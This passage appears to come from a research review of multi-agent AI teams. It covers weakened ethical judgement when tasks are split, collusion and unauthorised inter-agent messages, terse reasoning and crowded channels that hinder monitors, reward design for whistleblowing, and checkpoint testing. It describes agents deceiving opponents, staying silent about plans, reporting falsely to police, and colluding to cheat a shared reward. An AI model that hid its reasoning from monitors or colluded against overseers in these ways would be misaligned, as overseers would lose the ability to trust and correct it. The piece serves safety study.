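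| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The gap almost disappeared in two settings. In the third, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation both alone and in a team, but the team was still worse by the same amount. The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without teammates, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

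The study shows that dividing work can weaken ethical judgement even in models that haven't been trained together on the task. It doesn't test whether training strengthens or weakens this effect, and it measures what a team proposes, not whether any member reports it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes safety as often "non-compositional", meaning that a group may lack a safe property that all its members have. The foundation had earlier published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), in which Hammond and colleagues set out a wider list of dangers. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the publication, groups of agents can fail in three main ways:

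- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate although the agents share a goal.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate because their goals differ.
- Collusion is cooperation that others don't want, for example between competitors in a market.

The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and security weaknesses between agents.

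Training experiments provide the clearest evidence of miscoordination. Avalon-M1-Mini's agents failed more stag hunts late in training than early on, and Hanabi agents that played well with their own partners did badly with unfamiliar ones. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes research from Emory and Stanford on a related problem in teams without joint training, which could not match their most capable member even when told who it was. They tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

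The evidence on conflict is mixed. Training on hidden-role games made a model better at deceiving the opponent it had practised against. But by the end of training, Avalon's agents spent far less on harming a rival team, although no rival team had punished them for it during their normal work.

The closest evidence on collusion is OpenAI's finding that training sometimes reinforced unauthorised communication between agents, though this is quite different from sellers agreeing to keep prices high. Avalon's silent agents are even weaker evidence. They kept quiet about a plan they had refused to join, but there is no sign that they agreed to hide it.

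### Terse reasoning and crowded channels

If agents don't report a problem, overseers have to find it by reading what the agents write. Training may make that harder. Zarov and colleagues noticed that Avalon-M1-Mini's reasoning became terser, leaving out small words. They counted "a", "an" and "the" per 100 words of reasoning, excluding code, in 62 environments. The count fell over training, though not steadily. They suspect the deadline was responsible, because every word takes time to write.

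The missing words often contain the information that a supervisor needs. Suppose an agent writes "Safety test fails. Drop, ship." This could mean dropping the faulty feature or dropping the test. A teammate that has followed the work can tell which, but a human or model monitor that sees only this line has to search the earlier record to find out.

Messages can become ambiguous in another way. Thumbs-up reactions on Avalon's message board rose from about 0.5 to about 8 per rollout, and Zarov and colleagues say that many only acknowledged that an agent had read a post. If someone proposes switching off a safety check and gets three thumbs up, an investigator will want to know whether three colleagues approved or had only seen the message.

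Larger teams also produce more text to read. In long tasks, tokens posted to channels grew roughly as N^1.55, where N is the number of specialists. A team with eight specialists therefore posted about 25 times as much as a team with one, or about three times as much per specialist. Agents can cope by muting channels, but a monitor that does the same may miss an important post.

So far, this evidence points to a risk to supervision but doesn't show that supervision has failed. The telegraphic style was measured in private reasoning but not in messages, and the published examples of both are easy to follow. Training also didn't always shorten the agents' reasoning, which grew longer in the stag hunt. Zarov and colleagues did not test whether monitors missed more at later checkpoints.

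If the trend continued, it would also make the oversight results harder to interpret. The researchers' only evidence that agents considered reporting is what the agents wrote. An agent with a much terser style might consider reporting without writing about it, and a test would wrongly record that it hadn't.

### Rewarding justified reports

Zarov and colleagues plan to reward external reporting in future training. They have no results yet, so the case for this reward rests on their explanation of the decline. *Whistleblowing and the machine* argues more generally that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle and that the systems they work in should let them, but it is a position paper, not an experiment.

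The obvious danger is false alarms. Suppose a justified report earns 1 point and a false alarm costs c points. If an agent believes that something is wrong with probability p, its average gain from reporting is:

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty for false alarms, the agent should report everything. With a penalty of 1, it should report when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 4, when it is more than 80% sure. If a developer sets the penalty too high, the agent will stay silent in the doubtful cases that a person ought to check.

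The right penalty also depends on how common wrongdoing is. Suppose agents report 95% of real cases and 1% of innocent ones. If half of the training tasks contain wrongdoing, 99% of the reports are justified. If only one task in a thousand contains it, as might be true of ordinary office work, about 9% of the reports are justified. Overseers who receive about ten false reports for every justified one may stop reading the reports.

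False alarms happen even without such a reward. In a test covered by CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, the agent was a Claude model that Anthropic had set up to run vending machines. Training agents to report to the developer's own staff first would be safer, since a mistaken message to a colleague wastes a few minutes, while one to the police can do real damage. Training should also include cases where agents should not report. In a fishing game that Zarov and colleagues ran, agents never reported to the authority available to them, but they also kept their catch close to the sustainable level.

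A shared reward can also discourage an agent from reporting a teammate's cheating. Suppose a team earns 0.4 points for honest work and 1 point for copying a leaked answer, and a report cancels the score. Reporting the cheating lowers the agent's own reward from 1 to 0, so a bonus for reporting would have to be worth more than 1. But then the team could earn more by cheating and reporting itself than by working honestly, so in this case no bonus can encourage reporting without also encouraging cheating.

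The developer could avoid this by penalising the cheat separately from the agent that reports it, but that would mean giving up the single shared reward, at least in these tasks. Or the developer could have confederates commit the wrongdoing, so that the team can't stage it.

### Testing throughout training

Avalon's results show why it is useful to test many checkpoints. A developer who tested the whistleblowing scenario only at updates 50 and 190 would have found a reporting rate of 68% both times and concluded that nothing had changed. Testing only at update 170 would have suggested that reporting had almost halved. In the takeover scenario, nearly all the damage had occurred by update 100, halfway through training, when the developers could still have changed the reward.

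Running three scenarios 30 times each takes 90 runs per checkpoint, less than 3% of the 3,200 rollouts in Avalon's smallest updates, so compute shouldn't be a serious obstacle. But the tests have to use teams, because Shen and colleagues found that a model can give an acceptable answer alone and a much worse one in a team.

Frequent testing can mislead a developer who uses it to choose the checkpoint with the highest score. If a model's true reporting rate is 50% throughout training, a test with 30 runs has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the best of ten checkpoints will score about 64% on average by luck. Rerunning the test on the chosen checkpoint would expose this. If developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes the same three scenarios, the model may also learn to report only in those scenarios.

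### Training on conflicts between the team and its overseers

In most of Avalon's training tasks, a team's score and its instructions did not conflict. Developers could add tasks where they do. For example, a team might be able to finish a program sooner by using a database that its overseers have put off limits. Developers would reward only teams that left the database alone or asked for permission.

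There is little direct evidence that this works. Shen and colleagues built conflicts between profit and ethics into their tasks, but used them to test models, not to train them. Opus 4.5's improvement shows that most of the team's ethical disadvantage can disappear with a newer model. Its results on news recommendations show that the improvement may not extend to every kind of task, so a developer would need to include many different conflicts. Simply adding a reviewer doesn't seem to be enough. Shen and colleagues report that basic review steps did not close the gap, and that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

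Training on such conflicts could also make agents too cautious. The single agent that protected the bank's customers gave the bank very little of what it asked for. A team that stops to ask permission at every step also loses the speed that made it worth using.

Too much obedience would be worse. In the whistleblowing scenario, the engineers' own company makes the improper request, and an agent that had learned always to follow its superiors over its own judgement would sign the false report. Some of the training conflicts would therefore need to include overseers who ask for something they have no right to, and to reward teams that refuse and tell someone who can stop it.
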